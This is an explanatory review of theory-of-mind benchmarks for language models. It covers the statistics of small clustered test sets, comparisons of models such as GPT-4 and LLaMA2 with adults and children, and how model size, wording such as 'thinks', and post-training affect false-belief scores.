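In games, runs can differ even at a temperature of 0. Sohail and colleagues used that setting for three of their four models, but each run of the inspection game could still go differently because the computer opponent chose partly at random.

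### Twelve stories, 192 passages

The 3.1 points for the best of the 41 models assume that all 192 passages are independent, which they are not. Sixteen of them are about David and his wine, and a model that can follow one version of that story can probably follow most of the others. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same story are no more alike than results from different stories, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* items per story, the variance of the average goes up by a factor called the design effect:

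Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ were 0.3, for illustration, the design effect with 16 versions per scenario would be 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5. The 192 passages would then give as much information as about 35 independent ones (192 / 5.5), and the standard error would rise by a factor of √5.5, from 3.1 points to 7.4. The 95% interval around 74.5% would widen from 68–81% to 60–89%. Human accuracy on the task was 82.7%, which is outside the narrower interval but inside the wider one.

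More versions of the same stories would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, here 12 / 0.3 = 40. With 24 scenarios in 8 versions each, the total would still be 192 passages, but they would be equivalent to 62 independent ones, and the standard error would be 5.5 points. The same limit applies to human answers. Street and colleagues collected 29,259 of them, all on the same seven stories.

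A ρ of 0.3 is within the range of rough estimates for three tests of other abilities. Miller gives corrected and uncorrected standard errors for these tests, which imply a ρ of about 0.1 for a reading exam, 0.3 for a set of maths problems translated into ten languages, and 0.5 for a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. For that last test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

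In a balanced test, though, ρ can also be negative. LaMDA, one of the models in the study by Street and colleagues, answered "true" to every statement. Half the statements about each story are true, so it scored exactly 50% on all seven stories, with no variation between them. A model in the 41-model study that always favoured the start location would show the same pattern. The design effect therefore has to be estimated from each model's own answers.

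One way to do this is to resample whole stories. For the 41-model study, a program would draw twelve scenarios at random, allowing repeats, keep all 16 versions of each, and recalculate the accuracy. It would repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of the results is the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. With only twelve scenarios, even the resampled error is a rough estimate.

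### Comparing two scores

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good, because both took the same test. A story that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this shared part of the uncertainty cancels when the researcher compares them item by item. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

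Here *r* is the correlation between their scores across items. If both standard errors are 7 points, the standard error of the difference is 9.9 points when *r* is 0 and 4.4 points when *r* is 0.8.

Street and colleagues did compare answers statement by statement, but they treated the answers as independent. People did better than Google's Flan-PaLM, with a p-value of 0.017 based on 280 answers (70 statements about seven stories, in four conditions). A design effect of 1.5 would be enough to make the difference non-significant at the 5% level, and with 40 answers per story, a ρ of 0.013 would produce a design effect that large. So it isn't clear that people would also do better on seven new stories.

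A small effective sample makes real differences hard to detect, so finding no significant difference between a model and people does not show that they perform equally well. Several well-known claims of human-level performance depend on such findings. For these cases, Strachan and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For GPT-3.5 and people on the hinting task, the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference than if there was one. On Strange Stories they were only about twice as likely, which is weak evidence of equality.

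### Mixed-effects models

A simple way around clustering is to average the versions of each scenario and analyse the twelve averages. Researchers usually prefer a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that keeps all 192 passages and estimates how much the scenarios differ. In simplified form, the one that Trott and colleagues fitted to each language model's log odds is:

LO = a + (b + u) × K + other effects + error

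*K* indicates whether the character saw the object being moved, and *b* is the average shift in the log odds when he did. *u* varies by scenario, so the shift can be larger in some than in others. The other effects cover the remaining differences between the versions. If the wine story alone produced the shift, *u* would vary widely and *b* would be very uncertain, even with 192 passages.

They then checked whether leaving out *b* made the fit significantly worse. At a 5% threshold, about two of the 41 language models would pass by luck, so they corrected for multiple tests, and 14 passed. They also analysed all the models together, letting the shift vary from model to model. That analysis still treats two Qwen models as no more alike than a Qwen and a Pythia.

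NIST recommends a related method for right-or-wrong answers, and tried it on 22 models and three general benchmarks. It often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires extra assumptions about the data, only some of which researchers can check. NIST notes that few AI evaluators use such methods, although they are well established in other fields.

### Right on average and right every time

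Suppose two models both average 80% on a test of 100 items. The first always solves the same 80 items and fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of solving any item on each run. Over four runs, the first model solves 80 items every time, but the second solves only about 41 items all four times (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The average score therefore doesn't show how consistently a model answers a given item.

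NIST found a milder version of this in real data. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Even the best current models can score much lower when they have to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of tasks that people find easy, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant.

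A model's total can be stable even if it fails different items on each run. The second model above would do this, with totals usually between 76% and 84% (a standard deviation of 4 points). Even so, two of its runs would typically differ by several points, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, warns that a model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The 15 runs of Strachan and colleagues and the 10 of Holl-Etten and colleagues are enough to check whether a model fails the same items each time, provided one counts how often it solved each item and not just its total for each run.

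## How do models' scores on full batteries compare with people's?

In 2023, GPT-4 scored at least as well as adults on four of the five tests in the best-known battery. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B the false belief, irony, hinting, faux pas and Strange Stories tests. They ran 15 sessions of each test with each model and compared the scores with those of about 50 people. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results don't show what current models can do. But the study is still the usual point of comparison, and the researchers investigated what caused its most surprising scores.

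### Five tests, three models

The researchers tested the GPT models on the battery in April 2023 and gave it online that summer to human participants, who were native English speakers aged 18 to 70. According to the review file from Nature Human Behaviour, they added LLaMA2 later because a reviewer worried that nobody could repeat the study. OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time, but anyone can download LLaMA2 and test the same version.

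The table shows the gap between a typical session of each model and a typical person. Strachan and colleagues label these gaps Z, but they can't be ordinary z-scores. They all correspond to whole numbers of items or points (−0.42 on irony, for example, is five items out of twelve), so the table treats them as shares of the maximum score.

| Test and maximum score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
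| False belief, 4 stories | at ceiling, like people | at ceiling | at ceiling |
| Irony, 12 items | 0 (significantly better) | −2 | −5 |
| Hinting, 10 items | 0 (significantly better) | 0 (not significant) | −2 |
| Strange Stories, 16 points | +2 | −1 (not significant) | −2 |
| Faux pas, 10 stories | −4 | −8 | +1 |

GPT-4 did significantly better than people on irony and hinting even though the typical gap was zero, probably because many people also got full marks. Suppose GPT-4 gets everything right in all 15 sessions, and so do 35 out of 50 people. A typical person then ties with GPT-4, but 15 people do worse and nobody does better, and a statistical test that compares ranks will detect this. In such a case, GPT-4 is "better than humans" only in the sense that some people make a mistake or two.

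Four of the five tests had already been published, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, the researchers wrote 18 new items with the same logic but different people and objects. No model did significantly worse on the new Strange Stories items. Both people and LLaMA2 did better on the new hinting items, probably because they were slightly easier. Only GPT-3.5 did significantly worse on the new faux pas items, and its score on the original stories was already so low that familiarity with them is unlikely to have helped.

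One of the journal's reviewers still thought the tests showed little about reasoning. The reviewer argued that a child who correctly multiplies 241 by 3,728 probably knows how to multiply, but a machine may have seen that problem and its answer thousands of times. The reviewer also objected that the new false-belief stories followed the old formula: someone puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the first person comes back. Strachan and colleagues accept that new items are a weak control for tests with such a regular structure. They find new items more convincing for hinting and Strange Stories, where the model has to write an explanation.

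The reviewer also wanted false-belief stories with a changed structure. The researchers tried four changes, and the GPT models failed three of them. However, Strachan and colleagues report in their supplement that people failed two of the same three, so one can't assume that people will find a story easy without testing them on it. The researchers also compared results item by item and found no tendency for people and models to fail the same items, so similar totals can come from different mistakes.

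### Two misleading faux pas scores

LLaMA2 was the weakest model on irony, hinting and Strange Stories, but it got full marks on the faux pas test in 14 of its 15 sessions. On the same test, GPT-4 did much worse than people, and GPT-3.5 failed nearly every story.

Both GPT models recognised that the remark in the story would hurt someone. They lost their points by not committing to whether the speaker knew what made it hurtful (that the curtains were new, for example). Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew.

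Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models can't infer that the speaker didn't know.
- They can produce this explanation among others, but can't rank it above them.
- They can rank it highest, but don't commit to it.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers reworded the question to ask which possibility was more likely. A model that can't make the inference should still fail, and one that can't rank the possibilities should still not choose one. GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded question supports the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it missed the faux pas entirely in about 9% of cases.

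The GPT models' scores hardly rose when the researchers accepted any answer to the original question that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility. Most of the noncommittal answers evidently didn't mention it, and the models gave the right explanation only when they were asked to choose. Even then, their reasons were often circular, such as that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realising it. GPT-4's perfect score therefore shows that it favoured the right answer, but is weaker evidence of how it reached that answer.

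LLaMA2's high score raised the opposite suspicion, that it attributed ignorance to every speaker. The researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions, to test this. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, and at a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. The versions differ only in what she says to him:

- *Faux pas:* she describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes he isn't coming.
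- *Neutral:* she asks where the bar is.
- *Knowledge implied:* she asks, "Do you still write poetry?"

The question is whether Amanda is more likely to know or not to know that Michael was that boy. Relative to their answers for the neutral version, people said "didn't know" more often for the faux pas and "knew" more often when her words implied knowledge. Both GPT models shifted in the same way. GPT-4 was still more cautious than people. It was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral trials (47%), compared with 9% for people. LLaMA2 said "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge.

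The researchers also asked whether anyone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. The table shows how often each answered yes:

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2 reported an offensive remark in every story, even when Amanda only asked about the bar, so it was clearly biased on this question. The evidence of bias is weaker for the question about what the speaker knew. LLaMA2's answers to that question changed with the story in one of the two comparisons. In the other, the data were only about 1.8 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. LLaMA2 may have been strongly biased but still somewhat sensitive to what the speaker knew.

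The original test couldn't reveal any of this because the right answer was the same for every story. On ten faux pas stories, a model that always answers "no, she didn't know" scores 100%, and one that always answers "the story doesn't make this clear" scores 0%. If researchers rewrote five of the stories so that the speaker did know, the first model would drop to 50%. Averaging over the whole battery makes the problem worse. The faux pas and hinting tests have ten original items each, so the extra faux pas story LLaMA2 got right would cancel half of its shortfall on hinting. GPT-4's caution would also look like a failure to understand people.

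Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution comes from training meant to stop it from making things up. The reviewer replied that understanding hints also requires going beyond the text, and GPT-4 did well on those. The researchers answered that one can speculate in response to a hinting question but must reach a definite conclusion on the faux pas question. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no version of GPT-4 without this training to compare.

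Some people said that the speaker had done nothing wrong, because he didn't know, and the official marking counts this as an error. Strachan's team therefore scored only the question about knowledge. When they also tried the original rule, which requires all four answers about a story to be right, people's scores fell but were still about 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4's.

### The same tests in English and German

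In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on a version of the faux pas test, compared with about 60% in Strachan's study. Holl-Etten and colleagues told it to choose the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. They also used different questions and gave credit for correct answers that included words like "maybe", which GPT-4 used in 36% of its answers in English and 42% in German. It isn't clear which of these changes raised the score, but one would expect a rise if GPT-4's problem in Strachan's study was a reluctance to commit to an answer.

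The study was published in January 2026, when both of its models were long out of date. Besides a faux pas test, it included the Social Stories Questionnaire, in which the model has to find the lines of a conversation that could upset someone, and the Story Comprehension Test, in which it has to explain why a character said something, such as a white lie, a threat or a dare. The table shows each model's average over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The human averages come from earlier studies, some by the same group.

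| Test | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, German | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84% (3) | 80% (8) | 92% (1) | 92% (2) | 95% |
| Social Stories | 20% (4) | 28% (7) | 63% (6) | 67% (4) | women 70%, men 60% |
| Story Comprehension | 56% (8) | 56% (19) | 64% (5) | 88% (6) | 64% |

On the Story Comprehension Test, GPT-4 matched the average adult in English and was 24 points ahead in German. This difference seems more likely to come from the translation, or from how well the answers happened to fit the marking criteria, than from a better understanding of people's motives in German, especially as GPT-4 had probably seen far more English text. The test also has only seven stories, and in English GPT-4 got full marks on one with elaborate irony but only half marks on one with simple irony.

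### Children as the benchmark

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) report that most of the 11 models they tested did worse than children aged 7 to 10. They tested the models in the spring of 2023, and all of them are now obsolete. The 37 children aged 7 and 8 took first- and second-order versions of the Sally-Anne test and seven Strange Stories. The 36 children aged 9 and 10 took a version of the Imposing Memory test written for children.

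GPT-4 had the highest average by a wide margin. It was close to perfect on all the Strange Stories, while the children's scores fell as the stories got harder, and nearly every model outscored them on the hardest ones. The Imposing Memory test was the hardest for the models. Only GPT-4 did consistently well on it, and nearly all the others scored below the children. This version of the test had never been published, so the models can't have memorised it. Its long stories may also have made it harder for the weaker models.

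The children scored 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally-Anne story and 0.225 on the second-order one. These scores are surprisingly low, since most children of seven or eight know where Sally will look. However, naming the correct location earned only one of the three points, and the other two were for a typed explanation. If all 37 children had named the right place and earned an average of 0.35 points for their explanations, the group would have scored (1 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.45. A model could thus outscore the children just by being better at writing down an explanation.

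The comparison also favoured the base models. Their answers to the first question were often so confused that van Duijn and colleagues gave these models the correct location before asking for a reason. The children and the instruction-tuned models had to explain their own answers, even wrong ones. Despite this help, no base model reached the children's overall average.

### Up to six nested mental states

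Street and colleagues tested five models on statements with two to six nested mental states. They tested Google's models in February 2023 and OpenAI's the following winter. Newer models had replaced all of them well before the paper came out in January 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with people's answers decided by majority vote. It leaves out LaMDA, which answered "true" every time.

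| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 54 |
| 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 52 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 59 | 57 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 59 |
| 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 | 57 | 41 |
| All orders | 90 | 89 | 84 | 59 | 52 |
| Plain facts | 98 | 94 | 94 | 60 | 63 |

At the sixth order, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults scored 82%. The paper says that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there, but the difference was not statistically significant. People and GPT-4 differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better.

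People's scores drop to 82% at the fourth order, then rise to 98% at the fifth, even though the statements are more complicated. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different way of thinking at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing. A simpler possibility is that some of the fourth-order statements were confusing. The researchers checked for this and found no problem, but each order has only 14 statements, so two or three confusing ones would be enough to explain the drop.

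The weaker models, PaLM and GPT-3.5, got only about 60% of the plain facts right (bottom row), when guessing would give 50%. They were also much more likely to answer "true" if the question said "true or false" instead of "false or true". For PaLM, the share of "true" answers fell from 73% to 47% when the order was reversed. These models had trouble with the task as a whole, so their low scores on mental states don't show a particular difficulty with minds.

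### More recent comparisons

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that has since been superseded, did about as well as people on adapted Strange Stories, even in the hardest condition. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, compared five models with people, varying the number of clues in the stories and whether they included irrelevant information. The older and smaller models depended heavily on the number of clues, and irrelevant information misled them somewhat. GPT-4o's result is better evidence than a high score on the original stories, because the researchers made the inference harder.

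Models have also outscored people on tests of emotional intelligence, which cover related skills. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models took five such tests ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. However, the human average comes from the tests' original validation studies, so models and people didn't take the tests under the same conditions.

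### The shapes of the distributions

In these studies, scores often bunch at the top, fall into two separate groups, or vary very little from one run to the next.

Scores bunch at the top most obviously on false belief, where Strachan and colleagues didn't run a significance test because nearly everyone got full marks. The original part of the test has only four stories. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets full marks about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). At 97%, it does so nearly nine times in ten. Even a large improvement from one model to the next could therefore go unnoticed. When people also get full marks, equal scores show only that the test is too easy for both.

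In the results from Street's team, GPT-4 scored 89% and Flan-PaLM 84%, while the other three models scored between 50% and 59%. The average of 67% doesn't describe any of the five, since no model came within seven points of it. The three lower scores are close to what guessing would give on true-or-false questions, and models that differ in ability may look alike at that level, as they do when they score near the maximum. With only five models, the gap between 59% and 84% may also just reflect which ones the researchers chose.

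A single model's results can also fall into two groups. GPT-4 scored low on the faux pas test overall, but it was right every time on a few stories and did much worse on the rest.

A narrow spread between runs of one model shows only that the model is consistent on one wording of a test. In the study by Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-4's faux pas scores in English had a standard deviation of only one percentage point. The same spread among people would mean that many individuals with different upbringings, vocabularies and social experience had reached nearly the same level. On the Story Comprehension Test, GPT-4's runs varied by about 5 points in English and 6 in German, but switching between the languages changed the average by 24 points.

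A model's small lead over people can also look large if it is measured against the spread between the model's runs instead of the spread between people. Suppose people average 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 4, and a model averages 82 with a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. The model's 2-point lead is four times the standard deviation across its runs, but only half the standard deviation among people. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of them still score higher than the model's average.

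The closest equivalent to the spread in scores between people is the spread between different models. In the study by Street and colleagues, models scored from 50% to 89% on the same statements.

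## How do scores vary with model size, family and stage of training?

Street's team tested five models, too few to show why some score higher. Several studies from 2026 used larger samples of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so their sizes are public, and in some cases so is their training data. Larger models usually did better on false-belief stories, but much of the variation in scores had other causes. Many models also treated the word "thinks" as a sign that a character is wrong, which raised their scores on some stories and lowered them on others.

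### Forty-one models, 192 passages

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. On average, the models got 56.4% of the passages right, compared with 50% for guessing. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters had the best score, 74.5%, which was below people's 82.7%.

The probabilities shifted in the right direction in all 14 models that were sensitive to what the character knew. Some of the other 27 may also respond a little, since a test based on twelve stories can easily miss a small shift. In the analysis of all 41 models together, the odds of the start location over the end location were about 4.5 times higher when the character had missed the move (a difference of 1.5 in log odds).

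The researchers ran seven larger models separately. All seven were sensitive, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% (Mixtral 8x7B Instruct) to 73.4% (Llama 3 70B Instruct).

The researchers also tested whether the statistics of language can account for people's answers. If they can, a model's log odds should predict those answers, and knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction. For every model, including the seven larger ones, knowing this improved the prediction a great deal. People's answers also differed more between false-belief and true-belief passages than any of the 41 models' did.

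These conclusions don't extend to frontier models, the most capable at any given time, because the sample doesn't include them. Most are closed, so outsiders can't check how large they are, how much text they were trained on or whether that text included the test. Trott and colleagues think it plausible that such models would do better.

### What size explains

Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, but this trend is weak for models of similar size. It predicts that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would beat the 13-billion version by only about 3 points, and the smaller model actually scored higher.

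The figure of 8 points comes from a regression that predicts a model's accuracy from its number of parameters, the number of tokens in its training data and whether it had instruction tuning. Together, these three factors account for 44% of the variance in accuracy between models (R² = 0.44). Because variance is measured in squared units, knowing all three reduces the typical error of a prediction by only about a quarter (√0.56 ≈ 0.75). For example, if the models' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, predictions would typically be off by about 6.

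The remaining 56% comes from factors the regression leaves out, such as training data content and model design, and from noise in scores based on only twelve stories. Of the three predictors, only size had a significant effect. But the amount of training data may still matter, because its effect is hard to separate from that of model family. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on several trillion, and the two families also differ in many other ways.

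*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) gave the same 192 passages to 17 models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In a Bayesian regression, each additional billion parameters raised the log odds of a right answer by 0.05 (with a 95% range of plausible values from 0.04 to 0.07), so ten billion more would raise a 50% chance to about 62%. Larger models did better only on the false-belief passages, and did worse on the true-belief ones.

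### The effect of "thinks"

The decline on true-belief passages is closely related to the verb "thinks". Half of the 192 passages end with a sentence like "David thinks the wine is in the", and half with one like "David goes to get the wine from the". The correct location is the same in both versions, but people and models both favour the start location more often after "thinks".

Trott and colleagues suggest an explanation from linguistics. Someone who knows that the wine is in the garage would normally say that David *knows* it is there. Saying that he *thinks* so leaves open whether he is right, and can hint that he isn't. A model trained on large amounts of text could learn this association without using information about what David has seen.

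In people, "thinks" raised the log odds of naming the start location by 1.02, making the odds about 2.8 times as high. If people named the start location half the time after "goes to get", they would name it about 73% of the time after "thinks". The median effect in the 41 models was nearly the same, at 1.08. The mean was 1.6, but a few extreme values probably pulled it up. The effects ranged from −1.5, where "thinks" lowered the odds, to 11.67, which would make the odds more than 100,000 times as high. A regression produces an effect that large when the verb almost completely determines a model's answers.

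The effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the effects in models. Language statistics could therefore account for the size of this effect in people, although they did not account for people's sensitivity to what the character knows. The effect was stronger in larger models.

A model that habitually attributes false beliefs will do better on passages where David missed the move and worse on those where he saw it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this pattern. According to their coefficients, the word "thinks" roughly triples a base model's odds of a right answer on false-belief passages and cuts them by more than half on true-belief ones. Adults also found the true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference was much smaller.

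The study gives separate accuracies for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table converts these accuracies into the share of passages for which each model favoured the start location. A perfect model would have 100% in the rows where the character missed the move and 0% where he saw it.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
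| "goes to get", missed the move | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| "goes to get", saw the move | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| "thinks", missed the move | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| "thinks", saw the move | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |
| *Accuracy on all 192 passages* | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the start location 94% of the time when this was right and 81% of the time when it was wrong. It would score 94% on a test made up only of false-belief passages with "thinks", even though the verb accounts for most of that success. After "goes to get", its answers depended much more on what the character saw. It favoured the start location 54% of the time when this was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong. The 7-billion model had a perfect score on true-belief passages with "goes to get", but only because it nearly always favoured the current location after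 those words.

The 32-billion-parameter model is also strongly affected by the verb, but it separates the two kinds of passage better than the smaller models. It beats the 13-billion model by 9 points overall, which reverses the order that Trott and colleagues found. The two teams may have tested models from different stages of training, and they calculated word probabilities slightly differently, so the earlier result is weak evidence that the 13-billion model is better.

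Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked instead about Marta, who had moved the wine to the fridge herself. OLMo 2 13B still favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The choice of verb changed the ratio between the garage and fridge probabilities roughly ninefold. The model also gave the garage relatively more probability when David had missed the move, although his ignorance does not affect what Marta knows.

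The same model could usually say where the object was at the beginning and at the end, and who moved it. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the person who moved it later. So it could predict David's mistake about the wine without reliably tracking that David had put it in the garage.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the verb causes the shift. They measured how the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct differed between the two wordings, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed other stories. Adding it during passages with "goes to get" made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model's response to the verb drives many of its answers.

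### When above-chance performance appears

The makers of OLMo 2 and Pythia publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B scored over 80% on a grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens. The model needed some 300 to 500 billion tokens, around a tenth of the pretraining text, to get above chance on the false-belief task, and its performance kept fluctuating after that. The researchers searched OLMo 2's training data and found none of the 192 passages, so the model can't have memorised them, though it may well have been trained on other stories with the Sally-Anne plot.

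Rivière and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 with four sizes of Pythia. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, even the one with 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B also stayed at chance, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B scored above chance, so a model seems to need both enough parameters and enough training text.

The amount of training text alone could explain Pythia's failure. Its training ended at 299 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 7B was barely above chance at that point, if at all. But the two families also differ in their training data and methods, and comparing them can't rule out those differences as the cause.

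Rivière and colleagues describe the improvement as late, which may be consistent with the figure of a tenth. They chose checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals, so the last nine tenths of the training text take up only the final part of the learning curve.

Part of the change in OLMo 2 13B came suddenly towards the end of pretraining, when its accuracy jumped on false-belief passages with "goes to get" and dropped on true-belief passages with "thinks". A general shift towards favouring the start location would cause both changes, so a rise in false-belief accuracy during training doesn't by itself show that a model has got better at tracking who knows what.

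### What later training adds

According to Rivière and colleagues, instruction tuning helped OLMo 2 13B mainly with false-belief passages that end in "goes to get", and it did not remove the effect of "thinks".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar pattern across families. Their coefficients imply that instruction tuning multiplies the odds of a right answer on false-belief passages by about 1.4 with "thinks" and by about 2 with "goes to get", so the wording matters less. Reasoning training makes the wording matter more, since it roughly doubles the odds with "thinks" but lowers them by about 30% with "goes to get".

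The result for reasoning models is the less certain of the two, because the plausible ranges are wide and only two of the families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning models. The researchers also read the probabilities of the two locations directly after the passage, so these models could not write out any reasoning first. The finding therefore covers only how reasoning training changes a model's immediate answer, and the model might well do better if it could reason before answering.

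Other benchmarks don't show a consistent advantage for reasoning models either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, but worse in every pairing on ToMATO and in most pairings on HiToM.

Instruction tuning made a much larger difference on a second-order task in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). In one item, Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. Choosing randomly between the two colours would be right 50% of the time, so the base model was usually giving the cup's real colour rather than guessing.

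However, the base model did almost perfectly when the prompt led it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief. Instruction tuning may therefore have taught the model when to combine the two steps rather than how to combine them.

### When tuning lowers the score

Aoshima and Akiyama found that post-training, which here includes instruction tuning, can also make scores worse. They tested 11 post-trained models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models did best on plain questions about a story's events, less well on hints and irony, and worst on two sets of items about people who lack some information. Every model averaged below 0.6 on both of these sets, on a probability score where 0.5 is chance.

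The researchers label the first set "Sally-Anne", but its questions are about what a character will do, not where she will look for something. In one, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her trolley. The peanut butter contains a deadly allergen that isn't listed on the label, and the model has to say whether she will pay for the jar or alert the manager. The second set is about people who have been deceived, such as a customer buying a herbal tea whose maker conceals that it is toxic. The table shows the average scores of five models before and after post-training.

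| Model | Events of the story | Unaware characters | Deceived characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.66 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.30 |

Post-training improved all five models on questions about events but made all five worse on questions about deceived characters. The post-trained models scored between 0.20 and 0.43 on the two question sets about missing information, so they usually preferred the wrong answer. They tended to predict that a person would act on facts the person didn't know.

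The wrong options may have contributed to this. In both examples they describe what a responsible person who knew the facts would do, such as refusing the peanut butter or reporting the tea company, and post-training encourages models to recommend that kind of behaviour. A post-trained model might therefore choose the sensible action over the likely one. The study didn't test this explanation. It also didn't use the chat format that post-trained models are trained on, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

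Newer versions didn't always score higher either. From one release to the next, average scores on both sets tended to rise for Mistral's models and fall for Meta's Llama models. Because these models are small and each item had only two options, we can infer little from these trends about the large models most people now use.

### Where scores are far apart and where they are close

Scores vary widely among open-weight models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the false-belief test from Strachan's battery to 54 of these models, from 23 families and with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The models averaged 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief ones, compared with 98% and 99% for people. Yet between 16 and 34 of the models got all 14 main questions right, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

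The same split appears among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. On false-belief stories they averaged about 8 points less than people, but only two scored below people. If the other seven got everything right, those two must have averaged about 57%.

Larger models also did better on many of the study's other tasks, which covered memory, attention and confidence as well as theory of mind. A measure of general performance across all 13 tasks correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.80. Larger models may therefore do better on false-belief stories largely because they are better at tests in general.

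Scores vary little among the weakest models and among the strongest. The Pythia models all performed at chance on Trott's passages despite large differences in size. Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on 60 short stories like this one: Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Even a perfect score on 60 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

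Three open models with about 3 billion parameters failed this task and three with 7 billion passed it, but the size at which models start to pass depends on the test. OLMo 2 7B got only 57% of Trott's passages right at the end of pretraining. The cup story is much shorter and states directly what Carol sees, while in the wine passage a model has to infer from David's absence that he doesn't know about the move.

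Models from the same developer can also score very differently. In an experiment reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of nearly 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, assigned it only 12% to 35%.

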